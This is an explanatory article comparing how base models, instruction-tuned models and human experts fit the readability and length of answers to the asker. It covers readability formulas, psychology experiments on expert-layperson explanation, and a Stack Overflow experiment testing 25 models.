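# Do chat models fit the difficulty and length of their answers to the asker? Instruction-tuned models compared with people and base models

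## Answer difficulty, answer length and how they are measured

People often explain things more simply to a beginner than to an expert, as a doctor does when describing a scan to a patient rather than a colleague. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many of the questions that people used to ask colleagues, teachers and web forums, usually with no information about who is asking. Researchers have begun to measure whether the answers are still simpler for beginners and denser for experts, and whether the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant is responsible.

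Gobara, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Do LLMs Implicitly Determine the Suitable Text Difficulty for Users?*, give the example of a Python program that makes a list of the numbers 4, 5 and 6, tries to read item 3, and stops with the error "list index out of range". Someone in their first week of programming needs to hear that Python counts from zero, so the three numbers are at positions 0, 1 and 2 and there is nothing at position 3. A sentence on how to read the error message would also help. A professional who made the same mistake needs only "off by one, the last index is 2" and would find the rest tedious.

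Both answers are correct. The beginner's answer is longer and easier to read, so length and difficulty need separate measures.

### Three senses of "difficulty"

A question can be difficult in its wording, in the problem it poses, or for the person who asks it, and one kind of difficulty can occur without the others. "How can I tell if a program will ever stop?" uses only words a child would know, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer it for every program. "Could you elucidate the procedure for instantiating an environment variable?" is hard to read but can be answered in one line. Neither question is enough to tell how much the asker knows. The first could come from a curious schoolchild or from a lecturer opening a course on computability, and a programmer with twenty years' experience who learned English late may write only short, plain sentences.

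Whether an answer suits the asker depends on what the asker knows. Because only the text is available, most studies measure its wording as a stand-in for that knowledge. Gobara and colleagues hypothesise that the difficulty of a user's text is nearly equal to the user's level of understanding, and they use the first as a proxy for the second. They acknowledge that someone still has to check whether the level of the generated texts matches what users can understand.

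The difficulty of the problem confounds this proxy. Nearly any correct answer to a question about asynchronous authentication will contain the words "asynchronous" and "authentication", whoever asks and whoever replies. Harder-worded questions would therefore receive harder-worded answers on average, even if no one adapted their answers to the asker. One way to avoid this is to hold the question fixed and change only the asker. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) does this by adding a short remark to the same question, for example that the user is a developer or a child.

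Their question set also shows how the senses vary together in ordinary life. They had GPT-5 write 100 questions for each of 20 occupations, a quarter of them as an apprentice and the rest as people with 2, 10 and 20 years in the trade, and told it to tailor the content to each level. A veteran's questions differ from an apprentice's in both subject and style.

### Base, instruction-tuned and code-specialised models

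A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model has not been trained to answer people. Given a question, it continues the text in some plausible way, which may be an answer, a second question, or the rest of an imaginary forum page.

Developers make an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, by training a base model further on examples of requests and good responses. This is often followed by preference training, in which people, or another model standing in for them, judge which of two responses is better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a separate model to predict the judgements and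 then use its predictions as a reward. If the judges like clear, thorough or long answers, preference training teaches the model to give such answers.

Code-specialised models have had further training on large amounts of program code, and they may or may not be instruction-tuned. Gobara and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 family, which includes a base model (Llama 2), an instruction-tuned version (Llama-2-chat), a code-specialised version (Code Llama) and a version that is both code-specialised and instruction-tuned (Code Llama-Instruct). Comparing Llama 2 with Llama-2-chat at the same size is a far better test of instruction tuning than comparing two companies' products, because both models share the same original training. However, Meta changed several things at once between the two models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the example responses from that of the preference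 training.

Instruction tuning changes how a model stops. Generation ends when the model produces a stop token, a special token that marks the end of a response, or when it reaches an output limit set by the user or researcher. In instruction tuning, every example response ends with the stop token, so the model learns to produce it once the answer is complete. In a base model's training data, an end marker appears only where whole documents end, so the model may finish a decent answer and then keep going, by writing and answering a new question or repeating the same line many times. This over-generation distorts measurements of both length and difficulty, because the extra text is measured along with the answer.

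### Readability formulas

A readability formula turns countable features of a text into a difficulty score. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so 8 means that the text suits an eighth-grader, aged about 13 or 14. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or 9.9. A text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores 3.9 + 15.34 − 15.59, or 3.7. Shorter sentences account for nearly four of the six grades between them. Adding 2.6 words per sentence raises the score by one grade, as Ehara (2026) calculates in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, and so does adding one syllable in every twelve words.

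Ehara also applied the formula to 189 newspaper articles that editors had rewritten at three levels for learners of English. The score fell by 2.9 grades from the advanced version to the elementary one, which is for near-beginners, and 71% of that fall came from shorter sentences. The 2.9-grade gap is a useful yardstick for judging other differences in score.

The coefficients come from a US Navy study, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues took 18 passages from training manuals, blanked out every fifth word, and had 531 enlisted personnel fill in the gaps. They assigned a passage to a grade if half of the readers at that grade's reading level got at least 35% of the gaps right. They suspected that the scores overstate how hard technical writing is for technicians, because it repeats technical words that technicians already know. Scores for programming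 answers are open to the same objection.

The older Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two counts with other weights, and runs the other way, so that a high score means an easy text:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The two sample texts above score 59.6 and 86.7 on Reading Ease. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) gives the usual reading of the scale, in which a score above 60 means plain English and one below 30 suits university graduates. Because the two formulas weight sentence length and word length differently, they can disagree on which of two texts is harder. For example, a text with 12 words a sentence and 1.65 syllables a word is easier than the first sample text, which has 20 words and 1.5 syllables, by Flesch-Kincaid (8.6 against 9.9) but harder by Reading Ease (55.1 against 59.6).

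SMOG, short for Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, counts only polysyllables, meaning words of three or more syllables:

SMOG grade = 1.043 × √(polysyllables × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.129

An answer of 10 sentences with 12 words of three or more syllables has a SMOG rate of 36 such words per 30 sentences. The square root is 6, and the full formula gives a grade of 9.4. McLaughlin (1969) introduced the measure in *SMOG Grading* as a pencil-and-paper method, in which the user counts these words in 30 sentences, takes the square root and adds 3. He reported a standard error of about 1.5 grades. SMOG grades also run high, around two above Dale-Chall grades in his own comparison, because he set the grade at complete comprehension of a passage and other formulas required less. A SMOG grade of 11 and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9 for the same answer therefore need not conflict.

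McLaughlin found that SMOG's predictions were much worse for samples of fewer than 30 sentences, and *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* treats SMOG as statistically invalid below that number. Thirty sentences typically contain 600 words. The median human answer in the posts that Gobara and colleagues collected from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is much shorter, at 222 tokens.

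The newest formula that they use is NERF, the New English Readability Formula, which Lee and Lee (2023) proposed in *Traditional Readability Formulas Compared for English*. It drops syllables altogether and adds up three parts:

- lexical difficulty, from the age at which people typically learn each word and from how familiar the word is (0.04876 × summed ages − 0.1145 × summed familiarity, per sentence);
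- syntactic complexity, from content words, noun phrases and the height of the grammatical tree (0.3091, 0.1866 and 0.2645 times each, per sentence);
- lexical richness, as 1.1017 × unique words ÷ √(all words).

NERF then subtracts a constant of 4.125 from the total. SMOG counts "banana" as a difficult word because it has three syllables, while NERF treats it as an easy one because children learn it early. A specialist term that is missing from the age and familiarity lists adds nothing to lexical difficulty and counts only as one more content word. Lee and Lee present this as a fix for the inflated scores that older formulas give medical leaflets, and it should also help with programming jargon.

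The size of NERF's advantage over Flesch-Kincaid is less certain, because Lee and Lee fitted NERF to 69 stories from the US school curriculum and scored it on the same 69. Its average error was 2.2 grades, compared with 2.8 for the original Flesch-Kincaid, but refitting Flesch-Kincaid's three coefficients to those stories reduced its error to 2.5.

All of these formulas work better on passages than on short fragments. In the same comparison, the original Flesch-Kincaid put three versions of an article in the right order 93% of the time. When the task was to rank eleven versions of a single sentence, every formula except SMOG failed on all 360 sets. "How can I tell if a program will ever stop?" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2.5, which describes its vocabulary fairly but little else. *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*, which covers technical documents and the staff who read them, similarly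 reports that the formulas predict the difficulty that comes from a document's style, but not from its content, organisation or format. Layout can also distort the scores. A program that looks for full stops may count a hundred words of code or bullet points as one sentence, which alone would add 39 grades. Other evidence addresses whether the scores agree with human readers.

### Rank correlation and the mean absolute gap

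Once each question and answer has a difficulty score, researchers can test whether harder-worded questions receive harder-worded answers. They usually measure this difficulty tracking with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of the questions from easiest to hardest with the same ranking of the answers. If there are n question-answer pairs with no tied ranks, and d is the difference between a question's rank and its answer's rank, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

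The mean absolute gap, which papers call the mean absolute error, is simpler. It is the average size of the difference between each question's score and its answer's score, whichever is higher. In the example below, three imaginary models answer five questions, at grades 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.

| | Answer grades | Rank correlation | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three grades harder | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 1 | 3 |
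| Roughly level, neighbours swapped | 6, 4, 10, 8, 12 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Always about grade 8 | 7.9, 8.2, 8.0, 7.8, 8.1 | 0 | 2.4 |

The model in the top row tracks the questions perfectly, but if a question's wording reflects what its asker can read, all five askers get an answer three grades above their level. Rank correlation cannot detect this because it ignores absolute levels. The model in the bottom row does not adjust to the question at all, yet it has a smaller gap than the top model because it writes at the average level of the people who ask. Both measures are needed, since either can mislead on its own.

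There is also no established target for the correlation between the readability of questions and answers. Nobody knows how high it would be for a good teacher answering pupils' questions, though it would surely be below 1, and errors in the readability scores would usually lower the measured correlation further. Models are therefore usually compared with people answering the same questions, although those people may not be especially good at fitting their answers to the asker either.

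Length tracking is measured the same way but needs no formula. Researchers count the characters or tokens in each question and answer, then correlate the ranks. Gobara and colleagues assume that a longer question warrants a more detailed answer, which is a shakier assumption than the one about wording. A question containing two screens of error messages may only need an answer pointing out a missing bracket, while "How does garbage collection work?" is five words long and could take a chapter to answer. They concede this, noting that step-by-step explanations may help beginners but be redundant for professionals who prefer a summary.

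## How human experts adjust their answers to laypeople

Chat models are usually compared with people, and since the 1980s psychologists have tested how well people adjust an explanation to the listener. Speakers normally plan what they say around what the listener knows, which Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call audience design. In one of their examples, someone points at an empty chair and says "That woman is named Veronica". A listener who has just come in will not understand, because they did not see the woman who was sitting there a minute ago.

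The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a related rule for how much to say, the maxim of quantity. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, quote its first half as "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second half is to give no more information than that. How much is required depends on the listener. With the Python error, the one-line answer would be too little for the beginner, and the full explanation would be more than the professional needs.

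In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark tested whether people adjust to each other's expertise. They asked pairs of people, some of whom knew New York and some of whom did not, to arrange pictures of the city's landmarks by talking about them. Partners worked out each other's expertise almost immediately and changed their wording to suit, for instance by choosing whether to name a building or describe how it looked. Novices also learned names from the experts, which made the rest of the task quicker.

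People refer to the same thing in far fewer words as their shared knowledge grows. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe one pair who needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure the first time, 11 words by the third round and four by the sixth.

In these tasks, the partners could respond immediately. An expert who answers a stranger's question in writing cannot see whether the reader looks confused, and may never learn whether the answer helped.

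### Written answers with and without information about the asker

The experiments closest to that situation come from the University of Freiburg. In *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004) paired 60 advanced computer science students with 60 students of psychology and the humanities. Each pair exchanged typed messages from separate rooms. The laypeople sent six prepared questions, such as why a printer prints only one frame of a web page, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

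One group of experts saw a panel that rated the layperson's knowledge of computers, the internet and two technical terms relevant to the question, based on tests the layperson had just taken. A second group's panel showed ratings drawn at random from earlier participants, and a third group had no panel. The laypeople tried to answer the six questions themselves before and after the exchange, and two raters marked each attempt from 0 to 3.

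| What the expert saw | Average gain in marks | Follow-up questions per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate ratings | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No ratings | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Random ratings | 0.80 | 4.70 |

The panel did not help when its ratings were random, so its benefit came from fitting the answer to the individual, not simply from reminding experts that a layperson would read it. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether false ratings do harm, because the difference between random ratings and no ratings is small compared with the variation between laypeople.

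It is harder to say what the experts changed. They wrote longer answers for people with lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.32, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in length. Wittwer's 2005 dissertation, *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, also reports that neither the number of examples nor the number of technical terms was substantially linked to the ratings. Simple counts therefore missed most of the adjustment, although it was good enough to raise learning by half. Readability formulas could miss adjustments in the same way.

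Experts did change how many technical terms they used when the ratings were further apart. In a second experiment, with 45 pairs, Wittwer chose laypeople with similar, middling knowledge and misled two thirds of the experts about it. The panel showed these experts a rating either two points above or two points below the layperson's true level on a six-point scale. Experts used an average of 19.9 technical terms across their answers when the ratings were too high, 15.6 when they were accurate and 11.1 when they were too low.

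Laypeople learned less when the expert misjudged them, and by about the same amount in either direction. They gained 8.5 marks out of 18 when the expert's ratings of them were accurate, 6.2 when the expert overestimated them and 6.4 when the expert underestimated them. Overestimated laypeople asked more questions about what the expert's words meant (2.4 per pair, compared with 0.7 under accurate ratings). Underestimated laypeople seemed to want more content. They made 2.0 requests for further information, compared with 0.7, though the planned test of this difference narrowly missed significance. The two misjudgements correspond to the two ways of breaking the maxim of quantity, and asking follow-up questions did not make up for either.

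In a third experiment, Wittwer had the experts in 36 pairs think aloud as they wrote. Those with accurate ratings made an average of 4.1 remarks about who the layperson was and what they might know, compared with 1.5 from experts without ratings. When the layperson knew less, the experts with accurate ratings also devoted a smaller share of their statements to technical processes and a larger share to comparisons or practical context, such as the remark that SSH, a protocol for secure connections, matters for internet banking.

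Without ratings, the make-up of the answers was not significantly related to the layperson's knowledge. Each group had only 18 pairs, so chance might explain this result, but the difference between the groups was significant.

Every layperson in this experiment sent the same prepared questions in the same words, so the wording gave the experts no clue to the asker's level when they wrote their first answer. The experiment shows that experts cannot adjust to a layperson's knowledge when they have no sign of it. It does not test how well they pick up clues in questions that people write themselves. On a programming forum, those clues include the asker's code, what they have already tried and whether they use the right names for things. A forum expert has more to go on than the experts without ratings had, but usually much less than an accurate test score would provide.

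An answer also has to fit more than the asker's knowledge. In a web experiment reported in *Internet Experts' Planning of Explanations for Laypersons*, Nückles and Bromme (2002) asked internet experts how extensively they would treat particular concepts when explaining a topic such as the World Wide Web. The experts preferred to consider together how much the addressee knew, what the addressee wanted to do, and how important the concept was. Two beginners may need quite different answers if one wants to understand web servers and the other needs to repair a site. In *Navigating the dual nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish how a technical object is built from what it is for, and hold that a full understanding requires both. An expert who gives beginners mostly practical context may therefore make the answer easier but leave out part of the explanation.

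### Reusing the asker's words

An expert may visibly adjust by adopting the layperson's words. Psychologists call this kind of convergence lexical entrainment. Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen, in *Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts?*, credit it with reducing the effort partners need as they talk repeatedly about the same things.

Medical advice is convenient for studying how experts adjust their answers because many conditions have both a technical and an everyday name. German patients can call the same disease by its technical name, "Arteriosklerose", or its everyday name, "Gefäßverkalkung" (roughly "hardening of the vessels"). If a patient writes "Arteriosklerose" and the doctor uses the same word in reply, the doctor may have inferred that the patient knows the term, or may just be repeating it.

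In question-and-answer pairs from online health archives, patients' word choices influence the experts' answers. An experiment with 80 advanced medical students suggests that much of this is copying. The students replied by email to a fictitious patient, and an illustration also showed them some of the medical words. The words in their replies depended on which words were available to them, regardless of whether the patient had used those words. When the students reflected on what the patient knew, however, they showed some awareness of the patient's own wording.

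Speakers can also copy words from their partners. *Older adults adapt their lexical choices based on their beliefs* gives the example of a British speaker who says "spectacles" instead of the usual "glasses" because a partner did. The preregistered study also covers speakers who keep the borrowed word with later partners, when it reflects nothing about the new listener. Its main finding, though, is that older adults' choices depend on what they believe about their partner. Copying and judgement can both influence word choice, and the finished text seldom shows which one produced a particular word.

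Experts may also match some aspects of a question's style and ignore others. In *Impact of Scientific Versus Emotional Wording of Patient Questions on Doctor-Patient Communication* (2015), ninth-semester medical students answered a fictitious patient's question about mammography screening. Half received a version with phrases such as "scientifically proven", and half a version with phrases such as "makes me anxious". The researchers lost some records to technical faults, leaving 76 replies, 38 in each group.

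The students used an average of 0.92 emotional keywords in reply to emotional questions and 0.26 in reply to scientific ones, but their scientific vocabulary was much the same in both. The scientific keywords were words like "statistic" and "to prove", so they measure how scientific a reply sounds and are a weak guide to how hard it is to read. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human experts automatically match the register of a question, even when its topic stays fixed.

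### Misjudging what laypeople know

An expert who tries hard to adjust may still start from a wrong estimate of what the layperson knows. In the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's account, which Wittwer adopts, people first assume that others know what they know, then correct that assumption as they learn about the particular person. This is a poor starting point for an expert estimating a beginner's knowledge. If the expert corrects too little, or has nothing to base a correction on, they will expect the beginner to know too much.

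Wittwer reviews several studies in which experts overestimated what novices know or can do. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked specialists in mobile telecommunications to predict how long novices would need for an unfamiliar task on a mobile phone, and the specialists expected them to finish faster than they did. Hinds called this the curse of expertise. In another study, tutors overestimated how well their students understood biology. Trained teachers can also make this mistake. High-school teachers with advanced mathematics education overestimated how accessible algebraic symbols are to pupils who are just starting algebra.

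Experts also sometimes underestimate what laypeople know. When Rainer Bromme and colleagues asked computer experts how many laypeople would know various technical terms, the experts' estimates were too low for terms most laypeople did know. Wittwer suggests that people who are conscious of being experts may come to think that fewer laypeople know their vocabulary than actually do. There is more evidence that experts overestimate laypeople's knowledge, but the second Freiburg experiment gives no reason to think that overestimating harms learning more than underestimating does.

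Experts could reduce both errors by asking questions, but often they do not. In 1981, James Alty and Michael Coombs analysed face-to-face sessions at a university computer service and found that advisers rarely tried to find out what clients already knew or whether they had followed the explanation. In *Diagnosis and repair?*, Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues report that counsellors giving written medical advice online generally fail to notice where a layperson's understanding is wrong. Those who do notice tend to give the correct information without explaining the layperson's mistake.

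### Human answers as a baseline

A model that adjusts its answers exactly as much as human experts do would have the same faults, so human answers are a baseline, not an ideal. A model with a higher correlation than the human one does not necessarily adjust better. It might be estimating the asker's level more accurately or copying more of the question's vocabulary, and a rank correlation between readability scores cannot distinguish the two.

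On public forums, experts write for both the person who asked and strangers who may search for the same problem years later. If a beginner posts the "list index out of range" error, an expert might explain how Python numbers list items, then add a note for later visitors on negative indices and a safer way to loop over a list, which the beginner does not need. The expert may also use standard technical terms so that other people can find the page. On sites where readers vote on answers, experts have a good reason to write for the typical visitor.

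All of this makes an expert's answer depend less on the question, even when the expert has judged the asker perfectly. A chat model usually answers one person in private, with no later readers to write for. If a model's answers track the wording of forum questions more closely than the human answers do, part of the difference may be due to whom the humans were writing for. Testing which answer suits the asker better would require something like the Freiburg method, which measured what each layperson could explain before and after reading.

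## The Stack Overflow experiment: do answers track the difficulty of questions?

Gobara and colleagues gave the same programming questions to 25 language models and measured how closely the difficulty of the answers followed the difficulty of the questions. They took the same measurement for answers that people had posted. They hypothesized that instruction tuning teaches a model to adjust the difficulty of its answers even when nobody asks it to.

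### Questions, models and prompts

The researchers took the 1,000 most recent Stack Overflow posts as of 1 July 2023, joined each question's title to its body, and used the posted answer as the human answer. Most question-answering datasets have answers of a word or a sentence, which is too short for readability formulas. The Stack Overflow texts are longer. The median question body has 334 tokens, and 94.3% of the questions have more than 100. The human answers range from 3 to 6,545 tokens.

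The researchers removed the HTML tags, cut questions off at 2,048 tokens, which shortened 3% of them, and let each model write up to 3,072 tokens. They tested the following models (7B means seven billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training):

- Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat, each at 7B, 13B and 70B;
- Code Llama and Code Llama-Instruct, each at 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B;
- Mistral 7B, a base model, and its instruction-tuned version, Mistral-Instruct;
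- Vicuna 13B, which is Llama 2 tuned on conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share;
- Orca 2 at 7B and 13B, tuned on prompts that use a variety of strategies;
- OpenChat and Starling, two 7B chat models built on Mistral;
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each in a June 2023 and a November 2023 version.

All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. So the experiment is better evidence of what instruction tuning does than of how well current chat models fit their answers to the asker.

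The open models ran with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 but can reduce quality somewhat. Each model answered each question once per prompt. The final paper gives a sampling temperature of 1.0, at which a model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a second run could produce different answers. But Gobara and colleagues' February 2024 preprint reports greedy search, in which the model always picks the most likely token. The correlations are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which setting produced them. Base models are especially prone to repeating themselves under greedy search.

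The plain prompt was the question under the heading "Question", with no cue for an answer. The "simple" prompt began with the sentence "Please respond to the question using simple and user-friendly language." The "complex" prompt began with a similar sentence asking for complex and less user-friendly language. None of the three prompts gave any information about the asker.

To check the content, the researchers compared each model's answer with the human one using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The June version of GPT-4 scored highest under the plain prompt, at 0.699, and Llama 2 70B lowest, at 0.448. Neither a high BERTScore nor a good readability score shows that an answer is right. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written answers on Stack Overflow, includes a ChatGPT answer about undoing a change in Git, a tool for tracking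 versions of code. The answer explains in clear numbered steps how to use "git delete commit", a command that does not exist.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The table shows the rank correlations under the plain prompt and the mean absolute gap in Flesch-Kincaid grades for some of the models.

| Answers from | Reading Ease | SMOG | Flesch-Kincaid | NERF | Mean gap (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
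| People | 0.428 | 0.265 | 0.387 | 0.248 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.157 | 0.196 | 0.140 | 0.159 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.538 | 0.438 | 0.469 | 0.364 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.157 | 0.249 | 0.182 | 0.118 | 44.9 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.571 | 0.495 | 0.502 | 0.386 | 10.1 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.149 | 22.4 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 13B | 0.433 | 0.354 | 0.376 | 0.343 | 8.5 |
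| Mistral 7B | 0.361 | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.260 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 0.489 | 0.353 | 4.3 |
| OpenChat 7B | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.300 | 0.283 | 6.7 |
| Starling 7B | 0.281 | 0.328 | 0.265 | 0.340 | 7.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.555 | 0.452 | 0.491 | 0.380 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.498 | 0.430 | 0.428 | 0.323 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.443 | 0.407 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 3.7 |

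Harder-worded questions received harder-worded answers from people and from every model, but the relationship is moderate at best. In all eight pairs of models that share a family and size but differ in instruction tuning, the tuned model's answers track the difficulty of the questions better on all four formulas. The improvement on Reading Ease is 0.38 to 0.41 for Llama 2, 0.18 for Mistral, and 0.07 to 0.31 for Code Llama.

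Model size matters much less than instruction tuning. Going from 7B to 70B changes the Reading Ease correlation from 0.157 to 0.133 for base Llama 2 and from 0.538 to 0.545 for Llama-2-chat. The largest Code Llama-Instruct model has the lowest correlation of its family, at 0.322. Orca 2 is an exception, rising from 0.324 at 7B to 0.426 at 13B.

How developers tune a model makes a bigger difference. Mistral-Instruct, OpenChat and Starling are all chat models built on Mistral 7B, but only Mistral-Instruct tracks question difficulty clearly better than the base model on Reading Ease. OpenChat (0.359) is level with the base model and Starling (0.281) is lower, although Starling does better than the base model on NERF.

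Gobara and colleagues expected training on human preferences to help models match the asker's level, but their results give little sign that it is necessary. Developers fine-tuned Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct only on example responses, yet both models track the difficulty of questions about as well as Llama-2-chat, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. OpenChat and Starling do worse, although their developers used forms of reinforcement learning. Preference training may still have helped Vicuna indirectly, because its examples came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.

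Gobara and colleagues attribute Code Llama-Instruct's weaker results to its tuning for code generation, and conclude that the target task of instruction tuning matters. Another possible explanation, which would also apply to OpenChat and Starling, is that the models kept writing after they had answered the question. Developers usually train chat models with special markers around each turn, but the prompts that the paper lists have none, and without them a model may fail to produce its stop token. All three models wrote much longer answers than the other tuned models. Under the "complex" prompt, OpenChat's answers were about two fifths shorter, and its correlation rose to 0.511. If the missing markers caused the extra text, these models' low scores reflect the test format as well as their training.

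Tuned models mostly have smaller mean gaps as well. The best chat models' answers are on average about 3.5 grades away from the question, compared with 4.6 for people's answers. Neither is very close, since the advanced and elementary versions of Ehara's newspaper articles were only 2.9 grades apart.

The results for Llama-2-chat 13B seem contradictory, because it has the highest Reading Ease correlation of any model but a gap of 10.1 grades. A few abnormal answers probably explain this. Its average Reading Ease is 0.3, compared with 49 for the 7B and 70B versions, and its average Flesch-Kincaid grade is 17.7, compared with 11. Under the two formulas, both differences imply nearly the same excess in syllables per word, about 570 when summed over the 1,000 answers. A handful of answers made up mostly of long strings without spaces would be enough to produce that excess, because the scoring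 program counts each string as one word.

Such answers hardly affect a rank correlation, since an answer cannot rank lower than last, but they can raise an average gap without limit. SMOG also limits their effect, because it counts a 500-syllable word as one polysyllable. Llama-2-chat 13B has the smallest SMOG gap of all the models, at 2.0 grades.

### The effect of the three prompts

Gobara and colleagues write that correlations are consistently higher under the plain prompt, and take this as a sign that tuning has given models an implicit ability to adjust. But on Reading Ease, the plain prompt gives the highest correlation for 14 of the 25 models, including all four from OpenAI. The other 11 have a higher correlation with one of the instructions.

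| Reading Ease correlation | Plain | "Simple" | "Complex" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.157 | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.538 | 0.541 | 0.487 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.361 | 0.461 | 0.438 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 0.542 | 0.530 | 0.431 |
| OpenChat 7B | 0.359 | 0.424 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.498 | 0.413 | 0.297 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.443 | 0.432 | 0.370 |

Asking for complex language made GPT-4's answers harder to read. The June version's average rose from grade 9.6 to 12.2, and the correlation between question and answer difficulty fell from 0.498 to 0.297. A uniform rise would not have changed the answers' ranks, so the instruction must have raised some answers more than others. Answers to plainly worded questions may have had more room to rise. Llama-2-chat 70B's average rose much less, from grade 11.0 to 11.7, and its correlation barely changed, from 0.545 to 0.535.

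Asking for simple language had little effect on GPT-4. The June version's average fell by 0.6 grades and the November version's by 0.1. These models may already write by default much as they do when asked for simple language.

The most important result for the effect of tuning is that base Mistral 7B's correlation rose from 0.361 to 0.461 with the "simple" instruction and to 0.438 with the "complex" one. The two instructions ask for opposite styles, so style is unlikely to explain the increase. Both contain the words "respond to the question", which probably made the model more likely to continue with an answer instead of more forum text.

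With either instruction, base Mistral tracks the questions about as well as people do. Mistral-Instruct's lead over the base model shrinks from 0.18 under the plain prompt to 0.07 under the "simple" one, and disappears under the "complex" one. For the Mistral models, much of the gap between base and tuned versions seems to reflect whether the model treats the text as a request for an answer.

The same explanation fits Llama 2 less easily. Its base versions stay between 0.05 and 0.17 with either instruction, while the chat versions stay near or above 0.5. Tuning may have made Llama 2's answers track difficulty, or the base versions may need a stronger cue than one sentence. Researchers could test this by first showing the base models a few sample questions with answers, then cutting off each output where the first answer ends.

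### Do chat models track difficulty better than people?

Gobara and colleagues conclude that some models match text difficulty better than people do. Eight of the 25 models have a higher correlation than people on all four formulas, though some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance.

A 95% interval for the human figure shows how much it might change with another 1,000 questions. The usual method converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

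z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of about √((1 + r²/2) ÷ (n − 3))

For r = 0.428 and n = 1,000, z is 0.457 and the standard error is 0.033. The interval runs from 0.393 to 0.522 on the z scale, which converts back to correlations of 0.37 to 0.48.

The models' figures have similar errors, so a model needs a Reading Ease correlation of about 0.50 to be clearly ahead of people. All three Llama-2-chat models, Vicuna, Mistral-Instruct and the June version of GPT-3.5 are above that level. The June version of GPT-4 is just below it. The November version, at 0.443, is not clearly different from people on Reading Ease. It is slightly behind them on Flesch-Kincaid and well ahead on SMOG, so its ranking depends on the formula.

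This calculation treats the human and model answers as independent, although they respond to the same questions. A paired comparison would be more precise and might show a difference between the June version of GPT-4 and people. These figures cannot show how much the models' results would change in a second run.

Measurement error may also put people at a disadvantage. Readability scores are unreliable for texts of only a few words, and some human answers are that short, which is rare for a chat model. The researchers checked that the questions were long enough, but did not check the answers.

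SMOG probably exaggerates the problem. The formula cannot give a grade below 3.1, yet teachers' turns in the tutoring dialogues from the same paper average 0.57, so the software evidently gives very short texts a zero. If it did the same on Stack Overflow, a two-sentence reply would count as the easiest possible answer, however technical it was. This may partly explain why the human correlation is only 0.265 on SMOG but 0.428 on Reading Ease.

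The human answers may not be especially good either. For their own study, Ma and colleagues kept only answers accepted by the asker, and only if both question and answer had more than five upvotes and both users had high reputation scores. Gobara and colleagues describe no such filter, and they took the newest posts on the site. According to *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023), an acceptable answer took more than 13 days on average to arrive. Many of the human answers could therefore be first attempts that other users hadn't had time to vote on or correct.

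A chatbot may also have written some of them. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, but some users ignored the ban, as *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong* (2023) recounts. In June 2023 Stack Exchange, which runs the site, estimated that AI-written answers had levelled off early that year at about 2.5% of all answers, or 700 a week, and had since fallen to between 70 and 100 a week. That would be about 0.3% if the total number of answers had stayed the same. The company inferred these numbers from how many drafts users saved before posting, and a commenter on the announcement alleged severe errors in the method. However, a detector built by Ma and colleagues also flagged about 0.3% of answers, 146 of 50,000 from November 2022 to April 2024. They submitted 50 of the flagged answers for removal, and the site's reviewers accepted 47.

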